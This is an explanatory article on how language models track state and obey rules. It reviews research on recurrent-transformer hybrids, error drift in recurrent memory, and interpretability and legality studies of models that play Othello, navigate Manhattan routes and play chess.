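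### From small tasks to a full language model

Merrill and colleagues trained small models to predict the value of one of five variables after reading a program that swaps their values. A recurrent model and a hybrid stayed nearly perfect at every length tested, including 128 swaps, while a transformer's accuracy dropped quickly. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid scored only 36% at 128 swaps, where guessing gives 20%. The training programs also showed some intermediate values, which ordinary text rarely does.

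A harder task combined tracking with lookup. The five variables held positions in a long list of bits, and after the swaps the model had to give the bit at one of those positions. An agent faces a similar task if it has to work out who is on call after several trades and then find that person's spending limit in a long document. Only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed close to perfect. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can solve this task at every length. They also proved that a purely recurrent model can't do so in a single pass, and that a transformer can't either if TC0 and NC1 differ.

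The full-size model's results are less clear. These are the scores of both models before any training as chatbots.

| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Code, average of several tests | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Code, LBPP (kept out of Olmo 3's development) | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Mathematics | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| MMLU Pro (hard exam questions) | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| RULER, texts of 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 85.0 |

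The code scores barely differ, although code should benefit most from state tracking, since running a program means updating variables. This is weak evidence against the theory, because most of these tests require writing code rather than working out what it does. Part of the hybrid's 14-point gain on RULER comes from a different way of handling position in long texts. With the method that Olmo 3 uses, the hybrid scored 76.9, a gain of 6 points.

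The hybrid scored at chance on the swap problems in StateBench, so ordinary training may not teach a model to track swaps, even if its architecture can represent them.

Merrill and colleagues also put the hybrid through part of the training that turns Olmo 3 into a chatbot. It kept its lead on knowledge questions, but it scored 10.2% on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% for Olmo 3. They expect that training data adapted to the hybrid could narrow such gaps. They didn't study how the new architecture affects safety, so these results don't show whether the hybrid would break fewer rules.

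### Expressive power or training efficiency

The clearest benefit was faster learning. Olmo Hybrid reached the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on MMLU, a broad exam, with 49% fewer training tokens. For the smaller models, Merrill and colleagues fitted the prediction error L with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With the exponents a and b held equal across architectures, only B differed reliably between the hybrid and the transformer, at 83.7 against 94.9. A smaller B means that a model needs less data to reach the same error.

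Few exam questions involve swaps, so it isn't obvious why being able to track them should help. Merrill and colleagues suggest that predicting text consists of many small tasks. A model that can represent a task compactly may learn it from fewer examples than one that must memorise the common cases. That would lower the overall error for a given amount of data.

One of their comparisons counts against this explanation. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid did about as well without negative eigenvalues as with them on an average of mathematics, code and question-answering tests (0.667 against 0.669, where lower is better). Yet removing negative eigenvalues ruined the small hybrid's performance on swaps, so the general gains don't seem to depend on the ability to alternate. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but note that Gated DeltaNet may have other advantages in expressive power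 even without negative eigenvalues. Hybrids that used Mamba-2, a more limited recurrent layer, did worse than those with Gated DeltaNet, which fits their explanation better.

### States that climb through the layers

Mozer and colleagues give a broader argument for recurrence. When each new state must be stored in a higher layer than the last, problems start well before the model runs out of layers, because the lower layers can't use a state computed higher up.

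In their example, Fred takes a day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, then replied that Fred would very likely find a cash machine there. In Gemma2-9B, a smaller model, "bank" was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and resolved to a river bank only in the deep ones. When the model processes the later question, its shallow layers can't use that result and may link "bank" with "cash machine" instead.

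The conversation with Gemini is weaker evidence than the measurements on Gemma, because Gemini's first answer contained the words "river bank", which were available even to its lowest layer during the next turn. In another of the paper's examples, Gemini 3 Thinking wrote down 42 as its secret number and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Layer depth doesn't explain that error, because the number was already in the text.

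Mozer and colleagues call chain of thought a "cop out" for inferences that people make without noticing, because it uses time and text. They argue that running the same layers several times for each token isn't enough, because the state still moves to deeper layers. The model has to pass the state from one token to the next, either within a layer, as Gated DeltaNet does, or from a deep layer back to a shallow one. To keep this efficient, a model could pass the state on only once per sentence, or developers could add recurrence late in training. Another proposal keeps the ordinary transformer but changes its training objective to encourage better approximations of the state.

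Mozer and colleagues also claim that any model whose training can run in parallel over the whole text is limited in how it can update a state. That is true for arbitrary updates, but too strong for finite state machines, whose updates can be combined in groups, as in the tree for the cups. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues trains in parallel and can, in theory, run any finite state machine. Mozer and colleagues themselves list DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues as a promising direction.

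### When small errors add up

A recurrent model can still lose the state if its memory drifts. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) traces this to the affine updates that make parallel training possible. Gated DeltaNet's update is affine because it multiplies the memory by one quantity and adds another, and both depend on the current token but not on what the memory holds.

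In the parity example, two changes in a row should return the memory to where it started, whether that was 1 or −1. Their combined effect on the memory h has the form a·h + b. This leaves both 1 and −1 unchanged only if a = 1 and b = 0, but then it also leaves 0.9 unchanged, so an error never shrinks. Chung and colleagues proved that the same holds in larger memories, along every direction that separates one state from another.

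If each balance check shifts the memory by −0.001, an open account's memory drifts from 1 to 0 after 1,000 checks. That is halfway to "frozen", so the model can no longer tell which state the account is in. A nonlinear update can prevent this. For example, the function tanh(2h) moves 0.7 to 0.89, then to 0.94 and 0.96, where it stays, and it likewise moves −0.7 to −0.96. The function pulls each state back to its own value because its effect depends on the current memory.

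Chung and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of up to 60 events and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the length of the longest test sequences on which the best run was at least 90% accurate.

| Model | Parity | Counting in sixes | Three shuffled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 60 | 60 | not learned |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Simple nonlinear recurrent model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

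Parity is an easy test because its two states are far apart and each change reverses the sign of the error, so errors can partly cancel. On the three-object task, the affine models typically failed when the spread within each state was about as large as the smallest gap between states. The point at which the spread passed half that gap was a good predictor of how long a model stayed accurate (correlation 0.87 on logarithmic scales).

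These results seem to conflict with StateBench, where recurrent models stayed accurate on self-update problems with 64,000 updates. A likely reason is that StateBench's problems also contain overwrites, which erase the old value and any error in it. Overwrites erase mistakes in a chain of thought in the same way.

Olmo Hybrid shows signs of a similar problem. After chatbot training, its benchmark scores dropped sharply under some software settings, and storing the recurrent memory at higher numerical precision brought them back to about the same level. Merrill and colleagues suspect that rounding errors build up as the model updates its memory.

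Nonlinear layers can correct such errors, but they slow training because the model has to process each text one token at a time. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) limits the slowdown by using such layers sparingly. Its nonlinear layer tracked three shuffled objects perfectly on sequences longer than those in training. Replacing one recurrent layer of an existing hybrid with a nonlinear one improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them, and barely slowed training. Those gains were on language modelling and long-text benchmarks, so they don't show that one such layer is enough to keep a state from drifting.

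## Othello: models that infer the board and the rules in force

Othello is a two-player board game in which the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board. A list of moves gives the square where each disc was placed but not its current colour, because later moves can flip it. Small transformers trained only on such lists learn to work out the state of the board and almost always choose legal moves. They do this without the recurrent layers of Olmo Hybrid, although Othello games are short, at most 60 moves.

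### Why D6 is sometimes legal

Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the trapped discs then flip. A player with no legal move has to pass.

Here, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

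| Move | Disc flipped | Colour of D5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | White |
| Black C5 | D5 | Black |
| White C6 | D5 | White |
| Black D6 | D5 | Black |

Black's move to D6 is legal because it traps the white disc on D5 between D6 and D4. If White had played C4 instead of C6, D5 would still be black, and D6 would be illegal because it would trap nothing.

D5 never appears in the list of moves because the square starts occupied, so nobody can play there. Its colour depends on how many times it has flipped, and whether a move flips it depends on the colours of other squares at that moment. This is harder to track than "freeze status changed", which always flips the same bit.

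### What Othello-GPT learned

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and the model got no information about the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For a version trained on about 112,000 human championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

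Memorising games can't explain this. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the released model and found 34 illegal choices in 58,992 positions, or 0.06%. After a pass, the rate was 1.33%, about 23 times the overall rate. The move list omits passes, so the model has to infer from the board that one player couldn't move and that the other plays twice in a row.

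To test whether the model represents the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On an untrained network, probes with the extra layer were wrong about 25% of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The model codes discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" or "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate.

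Probes can partly recover the board just by detecting which squares have been played. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compared them with summaries of the game that include who played on each square and when, without simulating any flips. It concluded that the evidence that the model infers the board is strongest when squares are coded as "mine" and "yours".

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one disc, then compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This is strong evidence that the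 model uses the inferred board to choose moves.

The result also holds across several architectures. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned the board layout.

### One procedure or many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move at a time over a whole game, as a person would. Some researchers think it uses many local rules instead.

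In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that earlier researchers found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". That is correct if the move trapped discs down that column, but the neuron doesn't check the discs' colours, so it can be wrong if A4 was legal because of another line. Other parts of the network then have to correct it.

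Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting each neuron with a small decision tree of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

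The local rules are therefore real, but only part of the explanation. The move usually kept more than a tenth of its probability, and a small tree fit fewer than half of the layer 5 neurons well. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones, which aren't local rules of this kind.

The model also seems to use shortcuts late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. An empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up, so a cruder check may be enough. But editing the model's internal board changed its choices in this phase too, so the model was still using it.

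I don't think the two readings conflict. Many local rules can together produce a representation of the board, and the edits show that the model uses this representation however it was computed. The difference matters more for reliability, because a model with separate rules for separate patterns may never have learned the rule for a rare one, while a program with one procedure for flipping discs handles rare patterns as well as common ones.

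### Same state, same continuations

A model can make legal moves at a high rate without tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall, until all are full. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

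They proposed two stricter tests:

- **Same state.** If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the model gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the other. A single failure counted against the whole pair.
- **Different states.** If two histories lead to different states, some continuations are legal after only one of them. The test measures what share of these the model allows after the right history and rejects after the other.

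Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Othello-GPT and to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The directions gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest", so the models had to infer the taxi's current intersection. The researchers also added detours by replacing some of the model's choices with the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability. The last column shows the share of games or rides that stayed valid when 10% of moves were replaced.

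| Training data | Same state | Different states | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Without detours, all four models produced valid games or rides at least 99% of the time. The large differences in the table probably come from the training data. Experts and efficient drivers visit only a small share of the possible states, so a model can predict their choices well without learning what is legal elsewhere. An agent trained mostly on smooth customer-service conversations could have the same weakness.

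In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reuse the board when they learn something new. They gave each Othello board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a few examples. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71.

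Models fine-tuned to predict the whole board often got some discs wrong but still predicted a board with the right set of legal moves. They seem to have kept mainly what they needed for the original rule. That's enough to obey the rule, but it could cause trouble if the rule changes. Suppose a fraud hold and a court order both block transfers from an account. An agent that has kept only "transfers blocked" can't tell whether to allow transfers when the fraud team lifts its hold.

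### Losing the place on a good map

Vafa and colleagues concluded from the Manhattan results that the models were far from recovering the street map. The map they reconstructed from the rides of the model trained on random routes contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside that model and found an accurate map. The model made illegal turns mostly because it failed to keep track of the taxi's position.

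For 99.6% of intersections, the taxi's position could be identified from the model's activations at least 90% of the time. For 99.4% of intersections, the direction in the activations that represents the intersection also gave exactly the correct set of legal turns. When the position in the activations was changed to a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new intersection.

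The model represents about 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, this overlap can make the model more likely to predict turns that belong to other intersections. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

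In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the correct intersection was still the most active, but moves from other intersections also reached the output. A probe that reports only the most likely state would have detected no error in these cases. The model would appear to have represented the state correctly but failed to apply the rule, although interference in its representation of the state caused the error.

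Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports the diagnosis, but 2.7% of rides still included an illegal turn.

The same experiments cast doubt on the same-state test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories. The model failed the test on 94 of them, yet it represented the right intersection after both histories in every pair. When they moved the destination further away without changing the histories, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test seems to measure mainly whether the model can keep track of its position during a long continuation. However, the original conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes, where they could reliably identify the position at fewer than a fifth of intersections.

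Changes to training can reduce these errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a smaller model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, this model lost track of its position about one-sixth as often as the large one. An equally small model with ordinary training lost track one-third as often as the large one, so the new objective accounts for only part of the gain.

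These averages don't show that a model always obeys the rule. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history, and uses adversarial sequences to look for exceptions. Even the best Othello-GPT is not sound, because it chooses some illegal moves in ordinary games.

### MetaOthello: inferring which rules apply

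The rules of ordinary Othello never change. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on a mixture of games with different rules, without labels identifying the game. Each model therefore had to infer both the board and the rules.

| Game | Legal moves | Effect on trapped discs |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | Must trap a disc | All flip |
| NoMidFlip | Must trap a disc | Only the two at the ends of the line flip |
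| DelFlank | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | All disappear |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic, but with scrambled names for the squares |

DelFlank also starts from a more spread-out position. Each mixed model had eight layers and trained on 20 million random games from each of two variants.

Classic and NoMidFlip are the hardest pair to tell apart. Their boards match until a move traps three or more discs in a line. If it traps three, Classic flips all of them, but NoMidFlip leaves the middle one. The boards then differ, but the same sequence of moves may stay legal in both games for many more turns.

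A model can still estimate which game is more likely. The players choose at random among the legal moves, so each move has probability 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of legal moves. For a game g and a list of moves s, the probability is

P(g | s) ∝ ∏ 1/|V_g|,

with one factor for each move. Suppose there were 8 legal moves in Classic and 10 in NoMidFlip at each of ten turns. Every move that is legal in both favours Classic by 10 to 8, and after ten moves the odds are about 9 to 1.

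The best prediction is then a weighted average of the two games' predictions. In this example, NoMidFlip has a probability of about 10%, so if it has 10 legal moves, a move legal only in NoMidFlip should get a probability of about 1%. The mixed models came close to these ideal predictions, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

But a model can predict well and still break the rules. Even a perfect predictor gives some probability to moves that are illegal in the actual game, because it can't determine which game is being played. An agent that must not break a rule should choose a move that is legal in both games, if there is one. Training a model to predict the next move doesn't teach it to do this.

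### Shared boards and conflicting rules

The mixed models shared a board representation across games. Chawla and colleagues trained a probe on one game and used it to edit the board in the other, which worked almost as well as using the matching probe. Even for Classic and Iago, which use different names for the squares, the two sets of probe directions were nearly identical after a rotation (similarity 0.98, against 0.68 for random directions).

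Classic and NoMidFlip differed mainly on squares where their rules often produce different colours. In layer 4, the model computes a signal that is strong on squares where the two boards differ and close to zero elsewhere. One attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and later layers use it to favour one game's moves.

To test whether this circuit chooses between the rules, Chawla and colleagues used move lists that fit both games. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to moves legal only in Classic. Pushing the circuit towards Classic raised this share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A similar push to another attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

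With the circuit disabled, the model still put 96.4% of its probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over all positions would mostly hide this failure, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

### When the game is ambiguous or changes

The models were less reliable late in the game. After a move that is legal only in Classic, the probability of NoMidFlip should fall to zero. Probes showed that the model responded less fully to such a move later in the game. Its NoMidFlip board also became less accurate as the game went on, on the squares where the two games differ.

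The mixture of Classic and DelFlank has a different problem. DelFlank allows so many moves that its random games soon stop being legal in Classic. Of 20 million DelFlank games, about 19,500 should still be legal in both games after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one after twelve. A sequence of more than twelve moves that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from Classic.

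The model settles on Classic early in such cases. In layer 5, probes read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, while the same push in layer 5 barely affected the model's moves. Favouring Classic is right for prediction, but if the game is in fact DelFlank, the model has mostly lost the board it needs. A deployed model might likewise fail to track the state that a rule depends on if the rule rarely mattered in training, although these are small models and Chawla and colleagues trained each one only once.

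MetaOthello doesn't test a game whose rules change partway through. In its data, a move that is illegal in one game rules that game out for good, so the model can treat this evidence as a latch. An agent with a read-only mode that goes on and off needs a flip-flop, and training on MetaOthello wouldn't teach it to return to a set of rules it had ruled out. A useful next experiment would be to switch between Classic and NoMidFlip during a game, announce each switch once, and measure how many illegal moves follow.

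## Chess: a rule that binds only when the king is attacked

The test for a legal move is the same on every turn in Othello, but in chess it becomes much stricter whenever the player's king is under attack (in check). A plain list of moves doesn't show where the pieces are now, so a model that reads only the list has to work out whether the king is in check to determine which moves are legal.

Transformers break this rule mostly in positions where it forbids the most moves. They still break it when they can read the current position directly, so poor tracking of the board doesn't fully explain the errors.

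### Check, castling and en passant

A king is in check if an enemy piece could capture it on the next move. The player then has to move the king to a safe square, capture the attacker, or put a piece in between. More generally, no move may leave the player's own king open to capture. When the king isn't in check, this rule forbids few moves. The king can't move to a square that an enemy piece attacks, and a pinned piece, which shields its king from an attacker, can't leave the line between them.

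Suppose a game begins e2e4, d7d5, f1b5. Each move gives a start square and an end square, with letters for columns and numbers for rows. The third move brings White's bishop to b5. Black's pawn has left d7, so the bishop attacks the king on e8 along the diagonal. Black has only five legal moves, all of which block the diagonal. If the bishop had stopped at c4, Black would have had 30. If Black had opened with e7e5 instead of d7d5, the pawn on d7 would still shield the king, and f1b5 wouldn't give check.

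A model therefore has to derive check from the positions of the king, the attacker and any pieces between them, all of which depend on earlier moves. An account freeze, by contrast, has its own entry in the log.

Two other rules depend on the game's history, even when the whole board is visible. Castling moves the king and a rook together, and is legal only if neither has moved before. If a rook moves away and comes back, the board looks the same, but the right to castle with that rook is a latch and stays lost. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has advanced two squares to land beside it, but only on the next move.

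Castling and en passant rights are easy to track by StateBench's grades, because a lost castling right never comes back and an en passant right depends only on the last move. The positions of the pieces are harder to track, since this notation can encode the five-cup problem. FEN, the usual one-line code for a position, lists the pieces, whose turn it is, both kinds of rights and two move counters.

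### A small transformer trained on 200,000 games

The most detailed count of check errors comes from Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021). *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 200,000 games. The model's input gave only the start and end squares of each move.

To test the model, they gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game and the start square of the next move, and took its most likely end square as the answer. In one version, the start square held the piece the player actually moved, and in the other it held a different piece that also had a legal move. Each version had 1,000 positions and left out pawn moves.

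The model's answer was legal 97.7% of the time for the piece actually moved and 91.9% for the other piece. More than half of the illegal answers in each version left the player's own king open to capture. The table shows how often this happened, leaving out answers that were illegal for another reason.

| Situation | Piece actually moved | Another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| In check, king moves | 1 of 27 (4%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
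| In check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 (27%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| Not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 (4%) | 31 of 296 (10%) |
| Not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

The samples in check are small, so 7 errors in 26 are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 48%. But the difference from 0 errors in 835 is far too large to be chance. The zeros may not be exact, because the same appendix has a diagram of a bishop move that exposes its own king when the king wasn't already in check.

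The last row is also weaker evidence of obedience than it seems, because a model that had never learned the rule would still do well there. Only a pinned piece can break the rule in those positions. In check, such a model would probably be wrong most of the time, since a piece other than the king usually has only one or two end squares that stop the attack. Error rates of 27% and 48% therefore suggest the model had learned part of the rule.

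King moves had the same error rates in check as out of it, at 4% and 10%, so check itself doesn't seem to have confused the model. Errors were common when the rule forbade most of the moves the chosen piece could otherwise make.

### Rare positions, many pieces or strange requests

One possible explanation is that the model saw too few examples of each kind of check in training. Checks overall were probably not rare. About 5% of the test positions were in check, and if even half that share held for the 15 million training moves, the model saw roughly 400,000 positions in check. But a king can be attacked in many ways, so any particular arrangement of pieces may have been rare.

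Toshniwal and colleagues also suggest that the model has to work out the locations of several pieces from the moves and combine them. Their results with smaller training sets support this. The table gives the number of errors for the piece actually moved.

| Training games | Moves the piece could never make | Moves through or onto a blocking piece | Moves that leave the king open to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
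| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

Errors of the first kind almost disappeared. Avoiding them requires knowing only which piece is on the start square. The other two kinds also depend on other pieces, and both fell much more slowly.

This doesn't show whether the model had the wrong positions for those other pieces or had the right positions and failed to combine them. A variant trained with occasional labels for the type of piece could be prompted for the location of a knight or a rook. It gave a correct square 100% of the time for the type of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other types. If each of 20 pieces were independently misplaced 0.4% of the time, about 8% of boards would contain a mistake. That's well below the error rates in check, which suggests that the model failed to combine the positions. However, these prompts covered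 only the player's own pieces, and the attacker belongs to the opponent.

Unusual requests explain part of the problem. In one position, Black's king is in check and the model is asked to move the queen, whose only legal move is to block the check on c7. The model chose c6, which is illegal. A player would rarely block with the queen there, so real games provide few examples of such moves. This probably helps explain why the error rate rises from 27% for pieces the player chose to 48% for pieces the player didn't choose. It can't explain the 27%, because those requests came from real games.

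The model may have imitated how players usually escape from check without learning a general method. That would explain the higher error rate on unusual requests, but so would an unreliable general method. A better test would use pairs of boards that differ by a single attacker, so that the same move is legal on one board and illegal on the other.

### Predicting the whole state after every move

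A model can be tested on tracking alone if it never has to choose a move. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained models on 10 million human games from Lichess. After every move, a model had to predict 75 labels: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it was, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. A predicted state counted as correct only if all 75 labels were correct.

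They tested the models on new human games and on games in which both sides played random legal moves. The largest transformer, with 37 million parameters, had these results.

| Test games | States exactly right | Whole games exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 99.96% | 99.61% |
| Random games, cut to human lengths | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| Random games, full length | 72.93% | 4.87% |

The full random games averaged 328 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with 69 for human games. Cutting them to human lengths removed about nine tenths of the gap in state accuracy, so length explains most of it. But the error rate per state was still about 65 times as high as on human games, so the model was also worse at following moves that people would be unlikely to make.

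The transformer was right 99.95% of the time on sequences of moves that didn't appear in training, so memorised games don't explain its good result on human play. Every move in the random games appeared somewhere in the training data and only the combinations were new, so unfamiliar moves don't explain its poor result on random play.

On full-length random games, the transformer got the turn, castling rights and en passant rights all correct in 97.5% of states, all 64 squares in 81.3%, and both counters in 84.9%. The rights, which can't be seen on the board, were easier to track than the board itself, as their grades suggest.

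The counters matter for certain draws but not for whether a piece can make a move, so accuracy without them is more relevant to legal moves. Ignoring them raises the transformer's accuracy on full-length random games from 72.9% to 81.1%. The counters probably also explain part of the collapse in very long games. Between moves 400 and 420, only 0.04% of states were exactly right, although 96% of individual labels were. Human games rarely last that long, so the model had little or no chance to learn such high counts.

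### Mixed results for recurrent models

Walker and Lyons ran the same test on the recurrent designs SLiCE, Mamba-3, and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues (as in Olmo Hybrid). With about 8 million parameters, these got 97% to 99% of states right on human games, compared with 74% for the transformer. At the largest size, with 35 to 43 million parameters, the results on random games were mixed.

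| Model | Exact states, human lengths | Exact states, full length | All squares right, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.4% | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 73.5% | 85.0% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.0% | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 98.7% | 61.2% | 87.4% |

Gated DeltaNet has the worst score on full-length games because it got both counters right only 65.9% of the time. All three recurrent models, including Gated DeltaNet, tracked the pieces better than the transformer did. The last column is the relevant one for the check rule, and the recurrent models do better there too. But Walker and Lyons trained each final model only once, so another run might change the order of models with similar scores.

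Negative eigenvalues made little difference at this size. Without them, Gated DeltaNet scored 98.9% on the shortened games and 61.2% on the full ones. Removing them had ruined a small hybrid's ability to follow swaps, so these models may have tracked chess positions in some other way. At the three smaller sizes, though, negative eigenvalues helped on random games.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee an advantage in chess either. In the 2021 experiments, an LSTM gave legal answers for the piece actually moved 93.4% of the time, while the transformer did so 97.7% of the time. But the LSTM was less than half the transformer's size and learned only from the moves, whereas the models in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* were given the correct state after every move.

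### A transformer that can see the board

Giving the model the current position separates applying the rule from tracking the game. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions in FEN notation, each paired with the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. The model was free to choose illegal moves.

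The training data excluded certain positions, such as those with three white queens, which can arise only when pawns reach the far side of the board and become queens. All of the model's moves were legal in 2,000 test positions like those in the training data. In 1,000 puzzles of the excluded kind, 99.6% of its moves were legal.

In all four illegal moves in these puzzles, the model moved a pinned piece. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 of the positions, so the error rate was 1.2% in those and zero in the other 658. In one case, the model moved a queen to deliver checkmate, but the queen was shielding its own king. Since the model had learned to predict the best move, the strength of the move may have outweighed the rule, but four errors are too few to test this.

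The model could see the board and so had nothing to track, yet its only errors came from the rule about the king's safety. These errors were much rarer than in 2021. The visible board and the far larger training set could each explain the decrease, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The share of legal moves fell as boards became less like those in ordinary chess. It was 99.92% in complete ordinary games, about 97% in positions from real games with extra pieces or two bishops on the same colour, and 90.2% on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. If errors were independent, a player making 40 moves per game at the 99.92% rate would try at least one illegal move in about 3% of games.

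FEN also leaves out earlier positions, which matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Mészáros and colleagues found that their model was easy to draw against in this way. Better training on single positions couldn't fix that, because the input doesn't show how many times a position has occurred.

### General-purpose models in and out of check

Chatbots have learned from text that explains the rules of chess, but they also make more illegal moves when their king is in check. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave several models positions in FEN and asked for the strongest move. They used 500 common positions, 500 reached by ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces placed at random. All models made many more illegal moves as the positions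 became less familiar.

The table shows how often two of the models chose an illegal move when the pieces were placed at random.

| Model | King in check | King not in check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 21.9% | 0.9% |

GPT-3.5 seems to have been unable to read or use these positions. GPT-5 almost always chose a legal move when it was not in check, so it could usually read the board and follow the rules for how pieces move. It broke the rules more than 20 times as often when it was in check.

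Pleiss and colleagues regard the rise in illegal moves as their most robust evidence that models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But a failure to generalise does not fully explain the rise for GPT-5 with reasoning. Only 0.4% of the common positions were in check, whereas the reported rates imply that slightly more than half of the random ones were. Its overall rate of illegal moves on the random boards was therefore about 12%. If only 0.4% of the random positions had been in check, and the two rates in the table had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 1%. Most of its illegal moves on the random boards were made in check, and it rarely moved illegally on equally unfamiliar boards when it was not in check.

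The 21.9% probably overstates the problem for normal games, because when pieces are placed at random, several enemy pieces may attack the king at once, which is harder to deal with than an ordinary check. But the result also shows that an average over familiar positions can mislead, since only two of the 500 positions were in check, too few to affect the score much.

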